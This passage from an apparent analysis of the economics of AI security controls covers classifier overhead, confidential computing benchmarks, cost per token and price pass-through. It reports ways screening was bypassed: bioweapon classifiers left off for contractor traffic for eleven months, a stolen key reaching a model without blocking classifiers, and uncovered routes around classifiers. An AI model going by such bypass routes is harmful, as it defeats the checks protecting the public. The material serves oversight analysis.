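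Providers can exempt legitimate researchers, the people most likely to be refused by mistake, from some classifiers. This makes the service more useful to them, but it also creates a way around the classifiers. Under ASL-3, Anthropic can turn off certain classifiers for organisations it has vetted, and it continues to monitor how they use the model. It also runs slower checks after conversations have finished. These can use more computation because no customer is waiting, but they can't stop an answer, and they work only on conversations that the company keeps.

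### Eleven months without screening

Anthropic's contractor exemption, mentioned earlier as a logging failure, was also a screening failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended only for internal use turned off the biological-weapons classifiers for all traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and together they produced about 133 million exchanges.

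Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many could not have screened out even the less capable attackers the classifiers are meant to stop. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. The stolen API key described earlier came from the same platforms and gave access to Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers.

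Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate attack tests, and 62 from other use. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the attack tests. They found no clear misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is reassuring about the contractors, provided Sonnet 5 didn't miss dangerous conversations.

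Screening this traffic would have been cheap. If each of the 133 million exchanges cost two cents to serve, the total was about $2.7 million. Classifiers would have added about $630,000 at the 2025 overhead of 23.7%, or about $27,000 at 1%. Anthropic left the classifiers off by mistake, not to save money. The expense came afterwards, when it had to search all the exchanges for something that ordinary logs would have shown as it happened. Anthropic also had to revise its February 2026 assessment of the risk from its models from "very low" to "low", because it had overlooked the contractor platforms.

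Anthropic thinks the gap makes other undiscovered gaps more likely. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this is the right worry. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would see a good chance that they had found a route the classifiers don't cover, rather than a jailbreak that fools them. The attack tests can't detect such a route because they start with the classifiers switched on. Finding one requires an inventory of every path to the model and regular test requests along each. To address a similar problem inside the company, Anthropic has since begun building controls that keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

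### Downgrades without notice

A classifier can send a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page safety document for Fable 5, a model released on 9 June 2026, that it would do this with some requests about advanced AI development without telling the customer. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers objected within a day. Some also opposed the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI development, it should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have access.

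Anthropic changed course on 10 June. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for any refusal. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic kept the restriction, citing national security and its ban on using Claude to build competing AI systems. It said the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work was unaffected.

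Hiding a downgrade improves security because attackers who don't know that a request triggered the classifier can't easily learn to avoid it. But it also makes false alarms much harder for honest customers to deal with. A researcher who gets an ordinary refusal can rephrase the question, appeal or use another company's model, while one who gets a silent downgrade may spend hours looking for a mistake in the prompt, or publish a comparison that measures the wrong model. Even customers whose requests were never flagged can no longer be sure which model produced a disappointing answer.

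A visible fallback still takes time and computing power. The older model can't use Fable 5's KV cache, so it has to process the whole conversation again before it can write its first token. In a long conversation, the customer may notice the delay as well as the weaker answer.

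## Measuring the overhead and converting it into cost per token

The controls described so far add different kinds of overhead, from slower decode steps to extra computing power for classifiers. A provider can compare them by converting each into dollars per million tokens. To do that, it needs to know how much each control reduces a machine's throughput and what the machine costs per hour.

### Finding the lost capacity

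A fair test changes nothing except the control:

1. Fix the model, the hardware, the software versions and the mix of traffic.
2. Choose a latency target, for example that 95% of answers arrive at 40 milliseconds per token or faster.
3. With the control off, raise the load until the service misses the target.
4. Turn the control on and raise the load again in the same way.
5. Compare the highest throughput that still met the target in each case.
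6. Test start-up, model loading and failures separately.

Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, define capacity as the highest load a system can sustain within its latency targets. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Requests per second | Time per token that 95% of answers meet, control off | The same, control on |
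|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 ms | 29 ms |
| 15 | 33 ms | 36 ms |
| 18 | 37 ms | 40 ms |
| 20 | 40 ms | 46 ms |
| 22 | 52 ms | 70 ms |

The control cuts capacity from 20 requests per second to 18, a loss of 10%. A throughput test at 10 requests per second would miss this, because the machine finishes every request with or without the control.

Asad and Grunseid's benchmark of Nvidia's B200 chips is a good model for the comparison. They used the same GPUs and disks for both runs and changed only the protection. They repeated their main test five times in each mode, took the median, and restarted the machine before each test. An early run without these precautions showed a 16% loss on a workload that normally loses about 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in an abnormal state.

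In confidential computing mode, Nvidia restricts the GPU's usual timers and profilers because they could leak information, and the timers can return negative durations. Engineers should therefore count the tokens finished in a period timed with an ordinary clock. They can trace individual commands in a separate run, but this requires a debugging mode that slows the machine.

### Choosing realistic traffic

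The mix of traffic can matter more than the control itself. Confidential computing cost MiniMax-M2.7 about 3% of its throughput with answers of 2,048 tokens, but 14.4% with answers of 256. Agrawal and colleagues give typical lengths from three public records of real traffic:

| Service | Median prompt | Median answer | 99% of answers are no longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, coding, 2024 | 1,928 tokens | 8 tokens | 276 tokens |
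| Microsoft Azure, conversation, 2024 | 928 tokens | 41 tokens | 694 tokens |
| Kimi chatbot | 6,345 tokens | 30 tokens | 898 tokens |

Nearly every answer in these records is less than half as long as the answers used to produce the 3% figure. The records are old, and current models that reason at length before answering probably generate far more text. A provider should therefore replay its own recent traffic, with its real mix of short and long requests. Few published tests come close to this. Agrawal and colleagues reviewed the evaluations of twelve serving systems and found that only three used a diverse workload.

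### How tests go wrong

The easiest mistake is to test a nearly idle machine, which can understate the overhead. In Nvidia's own results for 1,024-token prompts and answers, protection reduced throughput by 2.0% with four simultaneous requests and 7.5% with 128. Asad and Grunseid found no measurable loss on eight GPUs with up to eight requests, but a 5.4% loss with 64.

Measuring under a light load can also exaggerate the overhead. With eight requests in the batch, the delay in sending commands to a B200 lengthened each step by about 50%, but Asad and Grunseid expect an increase of only about 15% at the batch sizes of a busy service.

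Comparisons of waiting time are especially unreliable near the load at which one system is full and the other isn't. With 32 simultaneous requests to their larger model, Wang and colleagues measured a median time to first token of 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without it. At 40 and 50 requests, when both systems were close to their limits, the difference was less than 10%. Their smaller model produced its first token about a fifth sooner with protection at two of the lighter loads. Throughput was a much steadier measure, falling by roughly 10–17% with protection across both models.

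An average doesn't show how long the worst-affected customers wait. Two-stage screening, for example, barely changes the average delay but makes a few conversations wait noticeably longer. Wang and colleagues report only averages and medians, and Nvidia only medians, so neither benchmark can show how many more customers would miss a latency target. A provider that promises a speed to 95% or 99% of its customers has to measure those percentiles.

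Results from a small model don't carry over to a large one by any simple rule. A fixed delay slows a small model more, but a small model on one GPU avoids the encrypted links between chips. The delay per command may also grow when GPUs run as a group. Protection added about 12 microseconds to each command on a single B200, while a command took about 31 microseconds in a protected group of eight.

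Uneven tuning can distort the result in either direction. Agrawal and colleagues cite NanoFlow, a serving system that was 1.91 times as fast as the system it was compared with, although its developers found that its central idea alone produced a gain of only 16%. Most of the rest came from general engineering. A security team could make the opposite error if it installs faster serving software along with a new control, because the speedup may hide the control's overhead. The team should tune the system separately with the control off and on, then compare the two best results.

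### Testing start-up, loading and failures

A steady-state test leaves out everything that happens before the weights are in memory. Asad and Grunseid did not measure start-up or attestation. An operator can time a restart from power-on to the first answer and multiply the extra time by how often machines restart. For machines that restart weekly, even several extra minutes per restart reduce output by less than 0.1%.

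Loading needs a separate test if machines switch between models. When Martínez Ibarra and colleagues swapped three models in and out of one H100, protection reduced throughput enough to raise the cost per token by 45–70%. Looser deadlines made the slowdown less visible to customers but did not restore the lost throughput. The protected system finished 70% of requests within 60 seconds, compared with 85% for the unprotected one, and both finished over 90% within 80 seconds.

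Failures can reveal bottlenecks that no single-machine test would find. Suppose a power cut stops all thousand groups of chips in the earlier example, and the key server can approve 20 groups a minute. The last group waits 50 minutes for its decryption key. An operator should therefore practise restarting a large part of the fleet at once, and test what happens when the key server is down, a certificate expires or a classifier stops responding. The operator must decide beforehand whether to refuse requests or serve them unscreened when the classifier is down.

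### From throughput to dollars

The cost of a token is what the machine costs per hour divided by the number of tokens it produces in that hour:

cost per token = *C* / (3,600 × *r*)

Here *C* is the hourly cost and *r* is the number of tokens per second. A hypothetical machine that costs $24 an hour and produces 10,000 tokens per second makes 36 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $0.67 per million.

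If a control takes a fraction *x* of the throughput, the machine costs the same but produces only *r*(1 − *x*) tokens per second. The new cost is therefore

old cost × 1 / (1 − *x*)

| Throughput lost | Cost multiplied by | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $0.67 |
| 5% | 1.05 | $0.70 |
| 15% | 1.18 | $0.78 |
| 35% | 1.54 | $1.03 |
| 50% | 2 | $1.33 |

When the loss of throughput is small, cost per token rises by almost the same percentage. When the loss is large, cost rises by much more, because the provider must replace the missing output with machines that also run slowly. The 17.7% that Wang and colleagues reported for a 15.0% loss of throughput is therefore the rise in cost per token.

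The formula leaves the hourly cost unchanged, which seems reasonable for confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid found that protection never increased power use and sometimes lowered it, because the GPU spent more time waiting.

Real machines don't always run at full capacity. If the provider sells only 60% of what the example machine could produce, each million tokens costs $1.11 before any security overhead. A provider that sizes its fleet for the busiest hour still needs 1/(1 − *x*) times as many machines to make up for losing a fraction *x* of its throughput. One that already has enough spare machines at that hour pays nothing extra until demand grows enough to need them. The formula also assigns the machine's whole cost to the answers, although prompts use some of its time and customers pay for them too.

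How a provider arranges its chips can affect the cost per token far more than encryption does. MiniMax-M2.7 produced 94% as many tokens on four GPUs as on eight. At the same rent per chip, using four cuts the cost per token by 47%, compared with a 3% loss from encryption. A provider that attributes a cost difference caused by the arrangement of chips to security will misjudge what security costs.

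### What a chip costs per hour

The example machine's $24 an hour would rent eight H100s at $3 each, which is close to what they cost in 2026. Newer chips cost much more:

| Chip | Date in 2026 | Rent per chip per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Early September | $3.28 | The trading platform Ornn |
| H100 | Mid-October | $2.74 in actual transactions; $3.53 advertised | A transaction index; the median of 36 listings |
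| B200 | Early December | $8.92 | Ornn |
| B200 | Early December | $6.62 | The research firm SemiAnalysis |

The September price comes from *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), the October prices from *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026), and the December prices from *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026).

The two prices for a B200 differ by 35%, which has the same effect on the cost of a token as losing 26% of throughput. Rents also change quickly. Over three months, the price of a B200 rose 40% by Ornn's measure and 20% by SemiAnalysis's. A comparison of a provider's cost per token before and after it installs a control needs to use the same rent for both, or changes in rent will obscure the control's overhead.

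Replacing a 5% loss costs $1.26 an hour on the $24-an-hour machine. On eight B200s, it costs $2.79 an hour at SemiAnalysis's price and $3.76 at Ornn's. The newer machine should produce more tokens, so the cost per token needn't rise as much as the hourly cost. A developer with a long contract may pay a different price.

Since the beginning of December, S&P Global has published daily benchmark prices for four types of Nvidia chip, both per hour and per million output tokens (吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). The price per token is convenient for this kind of comparison, but it depends on an assumption about how fast the chips run, so a provider should still use its own measured throughput.

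### Combining several controls

Adding up the percentage overheads of separate controls can give the wrong total. If one control takes 10% of throughput and another takes 10% of what remains, the machine keeps 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of its original throughput, a loss of 19%, not 20%. Controls that run on their own machines don't reduce this throughput, but they add the cost of those machines. If two checks on a prompt take 50 and 30 milliseconds and run in parallel, they delay the first token by 50 milliseconds, not 80.

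When a service has a latency target, the combined loss from several controls can be larger than the figure obtained by compounding their separate losses. In the earlier invented example, a control that added 4 milliseconds to each step cut throughput from 1,000 tokens a second to 800. A second control with the same delay would cut it to 600, a combined loss of 40%. Compounding two losses of 20% gives 36%.

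Controls can also make each other more expensive. Separate caches force the chips to repeat more prefill, which is where encrypted links between chips slow a large model most. The only reliable total comes from a test with every control switched on. Multiplication is still useful for a first estimate, as in this table for the $24 machine:

| Control added | Low estimate | Cost so far, per million tokens | High estimate | Cost so far, per million tokens |
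|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7¢ | – | 66.7¢ |
| Encryption during computation | 3% of throughput | 68.7¢ | 35% of throughput | 102.6¢ |
| Separate caches | 5.5% of throughput | 72.7¢ | 19.8% of throughput | 127.9¢ |
| Host monitoring | 0.5% of throughput | 73.1¢ | 0.5% of throughput | 128.5¢ |
| Classifiers | 1% added to the original bill | 73.8¢ | 23.7% added to the original bill | 144.3¢ |
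| Output verification | 0.25% added to the original bill | 73.9¢ | 25% added to the original bill | 161.0¢ |

The encryption figures come from Asad and Grunseid, the cache figures from Sun and Xiao, and the classifier figures from Anthropic. The monitoring and verification figures come from the earlier illustrative calculations. The sources used different models and traffic, so the totals are an illustration, not a forecast for any company.

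The same five controls add 7 cents per million tokens in the low case and 94 cents in the high case. The low case assumes patched serving software, the latest classifiers and verification of 1% of answers. The high case assumes unpatched software, the 2025 classifiers and verification of every answer. A provider may therefore save more by improving a control than by leaving it out. Adding the controls' separate percentage increases gives about 10% in the low case, close to the calculated 11%, but 104% in the high case, well below the calculated 141%.

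### Costs that don't grow with traffic

All the costs in that table grow with traffic. If a provider sells twice as many tokens, it needs twice as many extra machines to make up for lost throughput and twice as much computing power for classifiers. Other security costs, such as designing a key server, reviewing code and setting up access rules, stay much the same however many tokens it sells. Some costs, such as guards for each new building or a new probe for each new model, rise in steps.

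Anthropic's reassignment of roughly 150 engineers in 2026 gives a sense of scale. If each engineer cost $1 million a year and the work lasted three months, the bill was

150 × $1 million × 0.25 = $37.5 million

Both the salary figure and the three months are assumptions. $37.5 million would be 0.4% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion in that quarter, and more than a third for one with $100 million.

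Downing's figures imply that Anthropic spent less than $1.5 billion a quarter on computing power to serve customers in the first half of 2026. At $1.5 billion, a control that cut throughput by 5% would add about $79 million each quarter, more than twice the assumed cost of the engineers. The engineers' work should also remain useful for years with maintenance, while the lost throughput costs money for as long as the control is on.

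Engineering adds far more to the cost per token for a small provider. A hundred of the example machines, running at full speed, produce about 7.9 trillion tokens in a quarter. Spreading $37.5 million over them adds $4.77 per million tokens, seven times what the machines cost. With 10,000 machines, the same work adds less than 5 cents per million. A small provider wouldn't need 150 engineers, but it can't shrink the work in proportion to its sales, because a key server for a hundred machines takes nearly as much effort to design as one for ten thousand.

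### When chips are scarce

So far, the calculation has assumed that a provider can rent more machines to replace lost throughput. If it can't, it loses the sales it would have made with that throughput.

Suppose the provider sells the example machine's tokens for $10 per million and a security control reduces the machine's output by 5%. If the provider can get more chips, replacing the lost capacity costs $1.26 an hour. If it can't, it turns away demand for 1.8 million tokens an hour and loses $18 an hour in revenue, about fourteen times the replacement cost. It saves almost nothing by serving fewer tokens, because it still pays for the whole machine.

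The real loss is probably smaller. A provider short of capacity would turn away its least valuable work first, such as free users or discounted overnight jobs, and some customers would wait and come back. Shortages may also last only part of the day. If capacity is short for four hours in every 24, the lost revenue averages $3 an hour over the day, which is still more than twice the replacement cost. The provider could also take chips from its researchers, but that would slow their research.

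For much of 2026, chips were hard to get. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to "trying to buy drugs". Rent for the H100 rose 22% in the month to early September, even though the chip had been on sale since 2022. 정 attributes the increase to companies that couldn't get enough newer chips.

By the end of the year, the evidence on whether chips were scarce was mixed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had handed back some chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who suspect some developers rented too much. A developer with idle servers loses no sales to a 5% overhead. At most, it loses the rent it could have earned by letting those servers to others. But B200 rents were still well above their level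 three months earlier, so spare capacity at some companies hadn't made chips cheap for everyone.

Token prices have fallen while rents have risen. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Higher rents make lost throughput more expensive to replace, while lower token prices reduce the revenue lost if it isn't replaced. If the example machine's rent doubled to $48 an hour and the price of its tokens halved to $5 per million, replacing a 5% loss would cost $2.53 an hour and failing to replace it would cost $9 an hour. Lost sales would still cost more than replacement, but less than four times as much. The provider would also make far less profit on each token to cover either cost.

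## Deciding whether to absorb the cost or raise the general price

Once a provider knows what a control adds to the cost of a token, it can pay for the control out of profit or raise its prices. When a control protects every customer, as encrypting the weights does, the provider must decide whether to raise its general prices. Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that reaches customers as a higher price. Suppose a control adds 3 cents per million tokens, roughly what a 5% loss of throughput added to the 67-cent cost on the earlier example machine. Pass-through is 100% if the price then rises by 3 cents, and a third if it rises by 1 cent.

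If the provider raises its general price, some customers will buy less or leave. How much of the cost it recovers depends on how customers respond and on whether its competitors face the same cost.

### Pass-through in simple markets

Suppose many companies produce identical tokens at a cost of 67 cents per million, including a normal return for investors, and can all rent more machines at the same price. Competition keeps the price of tokens close to 67 cents. If every company's cost rises to 70 cents, selling at 67 cents no longer covers it. Some companies sell less, which raises the price until it reaches 70 cents, and customers pay the full 3-cent increase.

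Customers pay a smaller share if the industry's costs per token rise as it expands. In a competitive market, pass-through of a small cost increase is

*s* / (*s* + *d*)

When the price rises by 1%, sellers increase supply by *s*% and customers cut their purchases by *d*%. If *s* is 3 and *d* is 1, pass-through is 75%, or 2.25 cents.

In a severe chip shortage, sellers can't add machines to replace lost throughput, so the price settles where demand matches the available supply. A control that reduces every seller's throughput by 5% removes 5% of the tokens on sale. If the price starts at $10 per million tokens and customers buy about 2% less for each 1% increase, it has to rise to about $10.26. That 26-cent increase is nearly nine times the 3 cents it would cost to replace the lost throughput in normal times.

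A single seller without competitors may recover only half. Suppose its sales are proportional to *a* − *p*, where *p* is the price and *a* is the price at which nobody would buy. If each unit costs *c*, its profit is proportional to

(*p* − *c*)(*a* − *p*)

The two brackets always add up to *a* − *c*, so their product is largest when they are equal, which happens at *p* = (*a* + *c*)/2. With *a* at $20 and *c* at 67 cents, the best price is $10.335. If the cost rises to 70 cents, the best price rises by 1.5 cents to $10.35.

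This seller has very little reason to change its price. Staying at $10.335 instead of moving to $10.35 loses it only about $2.40 per $1 million of profit. For all but the largest sellers, even a short meeting about the price list would cost more than the change would earn.

Pass-through can also exceed 100%. With linear demand, customers become more sensitive to price as it rises, which discourages the seller from going further. Under constant-elasticity demand, they are equally sensitive at every price, and sales fall by about *e* percent for each 1% increase. The best price is then

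*p* = *c* × *e* / (*e* − 1)

If *e* is 2, the seller charges twice its cost. A cost increase from 67 to 70 cents raises the price by 6 cents, from $1.34 to $1.40. The seller still loses enough sales to reduce its profit by about 4%.

A company that bears the cost alone is the least able to raise its price. Suppose a rival sells a similar model at $5 per million tokens, and customers think the company's model is worth 50 cents more. The company can charge up to $5.50. If its cost rises by 3 cents and the rival's doesn't, customers would switch to the rival at a price of $5.53, so the company has to absorb the whole increase.

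Real customers don't all value the difference equally. In a standard model by the economist Harold Hotelling, two sellers compete for customers with varied tastes. If one seller's cost rises by 3 cents, it raises its price by 2 cents, and its rival raises its own by 1 cent even though its costs haven't changed. A seller absorbs nearly all of a cost increase only if nearly everyone would switch to save a few cents and its rivals don't raise their prices.

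| Market | Price increase after a 3-cent cost increase | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Many sellers with the same cost, who can expand easily | 3 cents | 100% |
| Many sellers, with costs that rise as the industry expands (*s* = 3, *d* = 1) | 2.25 cents | 75% |
| Single seller, linear demand | 1.5 cents | 50% |
| Single seller, constant elasticity of 2 | 6 cents | 200% |
| One of two sellers bears the cost; customers' tastes vary | 2 cents | 67% |
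| One seller bears the cost; rivals sell near-equivalents | Close to none | Close to 0% |

### Costs that stay the same at any volume

A fixed cost, such as the cost of designing a key server, reduces profit by the same amount at every price, so the most profitable price doesn't change. If a company could earn more by charging $11 after it hired security engineers, it could have earned more by charging $11 before. The company therefore absorbs the whole cost in the short run.

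The effects come later, through investment and market entry. Money spent on security isn't available for new models or data centres, unless the company can raise more. A newcomer may also stay out of the market. If it expects to earn $50 million a quarter above its running costs and has $40 million in fixed costs, another $15 million for security turns an expected $10 million profit into a $5 million loss.

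Losing a competitor can raise prices far more than the security overhead itself. Suppose *n* similar companies each decide how many tokens to supply, and demand is linear as before. In the standard model of this situation, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, the price is

(*a* + *nc*) / (*n* + 1)

The price is $4.54 per million tokens with four companies and $5.50 with three. If the fixed cost of security drives one of the four out, customers pay 97 cents more per million tokens. If security instead added 3 cents per million tokens to the costs of all four companies, the price would rise by only 2.4 cents.

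Long contracts can make chips effectively a fixed cost too. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had signed infrastructure deals worth $630 billion and couldn't cancel 70% of them by value. While a company has idle machines under such contracts, lost throughput costs it almost nothing extra. Once those machines are full, it has to pay for additional ones, which may cost much more than the average. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A growing company that uses its average rent to estimate the cost of overhead will therefore underestimate that cost.

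### Opus prices before and after ASL-3

Prices for Anthropic's Opus models are available from before and after the company activated ASL-3. The current price comes from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, and the earlier ones are Anthropic's launch prices.

| Model | Date | Per million input tokens | Per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024, before ASL-3 | $15 | $75 |
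| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025, first model under ASL-3 | $15 | $75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | On sale in late 2026 | $4 | $20 |

The price of Opus didn't change when ASL-3 arrived, and six months later it fell by two thirds. Anthropic may have absorbed the cost of the new protections, or it may equally have passed that cost on by cutting the price less than it otherwise would have. The price list doesn't show which, because nobody knows what Opus would have cost without ASL-3.

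Too much else changed at the same time. Newer chips and better serving software produce tokens more cheaply. Opus 4.5 may also have needed less computation per token than Opus 4, but Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes. The number of tokens needed for the same task can also differ between models. If a new model costs half as much per token but generates twice as many tokens to solve a problem, the customer's bill stays the same.

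Opus is also no longer Anthropic's most expensive general model. That is now Fable 5.1, which costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's highest output price for a general model has therefore fallen by a third since 2024, while the price of Opus has fallen by almost three quarters.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day as Opus 4 but without ASL-3 protections. Sonnet 4 cost $3 and $15, the same as its predecessor. Opus 4 also kept its predecessor's price, despite the new protections. This suggests that Anthropic didn't add a visible security charge at launch, but it is a single comparison between products whose prices rarely changed.

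A small charge would be hard to see in the published price anyway. Three cents is 0.15% of Opus 5.5's output price, and Anthropic has set Opus prices in whole dollars. If it rounds its ideal price to the nearest dollar, a 3-cent increase has about a 3% chance of changing the published price, and any change would be a full dollar.

Many customers don't pay the list price. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes multi-year deals in which business customers promise to spend a minimum amount in return for cheaper tokens. Anthropic could recover security costs by offering smaller discounts, and outsiders wouldn't see the change.

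Subscribers pay a flat fee, but the cost of serving them varies widely with how much they use. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reports that the usage on a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at API prices. If the average price is $14 per million tokens, that is a billion tokens, and an extra 3 cents per million would add $30 to the cost of serving that account. The provider would have to absorb the increase or raise the fee for all subscribers, including light users.

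### How much Anthropic could absorb

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to list its stock, led to the first detailed public accounts of its margins. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion. Kahn puts the cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion, which implies a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service) of 85%. Palazzolo gives the same percentage in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

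Research uses up most of that margin. Tully reports an adjusted operating margin of only 10% for the same six months. Operating margin is what remains after research, staff and other running expenses. The adjusted figure excludes stock-based pay and some other non-cash charges.

Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research. That is more than its total computing bill for the half-year, $8.9 billion, so the $9.7 billion probably includes other research expenses, such as salaries. If serving took $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion, about $6.5 billion remained for research and everything else.

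If the whole $2.4 billion was for machines, a control that cut throughput by 5% would have added about $126 million to costs, or 0.8% of revenue. That is tiny compared with a gross margin of 85%, but it is about 8% of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, enough for investors to notice.

The earlier estimates for five combined controls give a wider range. At the low estimate, an 11% increase in serving costs would have come to $264 million, about a sixth of the adjusted profit. At the high estimate, a 141% increase would have come to $3.4 billion, more than twice the profit. Anthropic could have absorbed the lower cost, but with the higher one it would have had to raise prices, cut research or accept a loss.

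Anthropic's November amendment added results for the third quarter:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | Rijo |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion | Tully; Sacra |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $2.08 | $1.72 | Sacra |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss | Rijo |
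| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | Nolan |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes the smaller adjusted margin largely to the expensive short-term computing. The operating loss also includes $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Security may have contributed to the rise in computing costs, but no published account lists its cost separately.

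The 5% overhead would have cost Anthropic roughly a tenth as much as its price cuts did. Anthropic estimates that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. At the first half's average serving costs, the overhead would have been about $63 million a quarter.

We can't tell from these finances how much of a cost increase Anthropic would pass on. A single seller with linear demand and an 85% margin would still raise its price by 1.5 cents after a 3-cent cost increase. With constant-elasticity demand and the same margin, the seller would charge almost seven times its cost and raise its price by about 20 cents. But customers would then have to cut their purchases by only about 1.2% for each 1% rise in price, which seems too low when, as Kahn notes, many of them can reduce their usage or leave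 with little or no notice.

Anthropic has some legal freedom to accept lower profits because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Sacra, although $69.8 billion in contract payments fall due within twelve months. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before fees.

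Anthropic has the money, but it may not intend to spend it this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. New shareholders may well make such spending harder to defend, especially when it produces no results they can see.

### The ceiling from open-weight models

When protecting the weights makes a frontier model more expensive to serve, companies that host open-weight models face no matching increase. The frontier developer is then the only seller that bears this cost, at least among those competing for customers who consider an open model good enough.

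Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open models can hold prices down without winning many customers. A customer can use a cheap alternative to negotiate and then stay with its current supplier. Suppose an open model costs $3 per million tokens and a frontier model costs $10. A law firm that values the frontier model's better answers at an extra $12 per million tokens will pay the additional $7, but a shop that values them at an extra $1 won't. As open models improve, that extra value shrinks and fewer customers will pay the higher price.

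Good alternatives are becoming easier to use. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Sacra says American hosts such as Fireworks offer it on US servers without keeping customers' data, which answers two common objections to using a Chinese model. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier version of Kimi. Meta has published the weights of an 816-billion-weight model that, according to Patience, runs on two Mac Studio desktops.

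Switching between models is also getting easier. Patience describes a small Microsoft model that routes requests between models, and a Google agent that picks a model for each job based on quality and cost, currently from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. If software compares prices for every request, a provider can lose business within minutes of even a modest price increase.

The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that customers speaking at a business conference said cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with open models, had helped them control their spending. Morales had described companies turning to Chinese and open models in June, when their AI bills were rising. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, also links falling prices to better open models.

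It is harder to measure how much of the fall in prices open models caused. Anthropic would have had to respond to OpenAI's price cuts even without open models. The $600 million also includes discounts that large customers might have won anyway.

Customers will clearly pay well above the cost of serving, since Anthropic has had an 85% gross margin and can charge two and a half times as much for Fable 5.1 as for Opus 5.5. Lorica reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, which suggests that many customers will pay for the newest model rather than settle for a cheaper one that is nearly as good.

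How much of the cost a frontier developer can pass on to customers therefore probably depends on the work. For routine jobs, it has to absorb most of the cost of protecting its weights or lose the business to an open model. For the hardest jobs, its main competitors are other frontier developers, which also have valuable weights to protect. If their security costs rise at about the same time, they can all raise prices with less risk of losing customers to each other.

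### Rules that apply to every seller

A law could raise those costs together. If one company adopts a control voluntarily and its rivals don't, it may recover almost none of the 3 cents. If every seller must adopt the control, customers in a competitive market will pay up to the full 3 cents, and no company will lose business for adopting it. Companies that want better security but fear being undercut could then afford it.

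Anthropic uses similar reasoning about slowing AI development. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that the company will pay for outside evaluators inside the company but will slow down further only if the whole industry does. The reasoning is convincing for security controls that add to the cost of every token, but it doesn't excuse a company from cheap measures. A company with Anthropic's margins can afford a 1% overhead whatever its rivals do.

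A common rule also has to cover the products that customers would switch to. A rule about protecting weights does not remove competition from open models. Rules on customer privacy or dangerous requests could also apply to companies that host open models, but a customer who downloads a model can run it without screening. Foreign sellers may also escape the rule unless it covers everyone who sells into the country.

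Smaller companies have good reason to object. Suppose a rule adds 3 cents per million tokens to every seller's costs and also requires $5 million a quarter in engineering, audits and paperwork:

| | Large seller | Small seller |
|---|---|---|
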